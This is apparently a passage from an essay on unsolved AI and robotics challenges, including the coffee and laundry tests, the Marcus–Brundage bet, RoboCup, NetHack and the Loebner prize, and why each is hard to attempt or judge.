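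The open physical challenges take place in surroundings that the builders have not seen, unlike a marked running course or a table tennis table of fixed size. Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, proposed that a robot enter an ordinary house, find the coffee, the machine and a mug, and work out how to use them. Second Thoughts set a similar condition for laundry: neither the robot nor its developers may have seen the house, but the owner can explain where things are, as they would to a house-sitter.

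Small mistakes also add up over long tasks. Suppose that doing the laundry takes 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 98% of the time. It will finish without a mistake in 67% of homes, but it will do so in five homes in a row only 13% of the time. A robot that can correct its own mistakes would do much better, so recovering from mistakes may matter as much as avoiding them.

In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. That is progress on unfamiliar surroundings, but the company chose the tasks. Also in 2025, users of the forecasting site Manifold gave a robot a 39% chance of passing the coffee test before 2029 (*Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*). The 2022 panel expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2027, five and a half years later than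 the 2016 panel had expected.

Judging is another obstacle, because no program can reliably mark a novel for reinforcement learning. One task in the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is to turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, which machines already do for some long proofs. Three others, which a program can't reliably mark, call for books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, film scripts worthy of an Oscar and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Brundage wins only if AI completes eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, so it has to succeed at one or more of those three.

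### Often tried and seldom tried

Driving is still an open challenge after many capable teams have worked on it with billions of dollars, which is strong evidence that it is difficult. RoboCup has also had plenty of attention. It grew from 38 teams to more than 300 in its first 25 years, according to Engadget's *After 25 years, we still don't see bicycle kicks at the RoboCup*. But most of the teams' work went into building robots that could play each other at all. As recently as November 2026, robots at a humanoid tournament in Rome played only other robots, according to Mesazhi's *Robotët humanoidë garojnë në një ndeshje futbolli në Romë*.

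Finishing NetHack is still an open challenge for programs, but only in the game's newer versions. The game dates from 1987, generates new dungeons each time, and ends for good when the player's character dies. A hand-written program called BotHack finished an older version in 2015, with the help of tricks that later versions made much harder to use. Facebook researchers released software for training programs on the game in 2020. In a contest the following year, the best hand-written programs beat the best neural networks, but no program finished the game.

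In 2024 another group tested language models on NetHack, and the best scored under 2% on a measure of progress through the game. Those models are now two years old. NetHack needs no robot or judges, and a program can play it thousands of times a day. In these respects it resembles ARC-AGI-3, which lasted less than six months, although a game of NetHack is far longer. A serious but failed attempt by a leading laboratory would be better evidence of NetHack's difficulty than the six years in which few have tried.

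Loebner's prize for the Turing test had the opposite problem, because programs attempted it regularly but the contests were too easy. Hugh Loebner, a businessman, offered $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test, according to Gigamonkeys. At the first contest, in 1991, the organisers limited each conversation to one topic because they knew that no program could manage more. One human participant, Cynthia Clay, knew so much about Shakespeare that three judges took her for a computer. Years of contests like this give little indication of how a machine would do in Kapor and Kurzweil's interviews.
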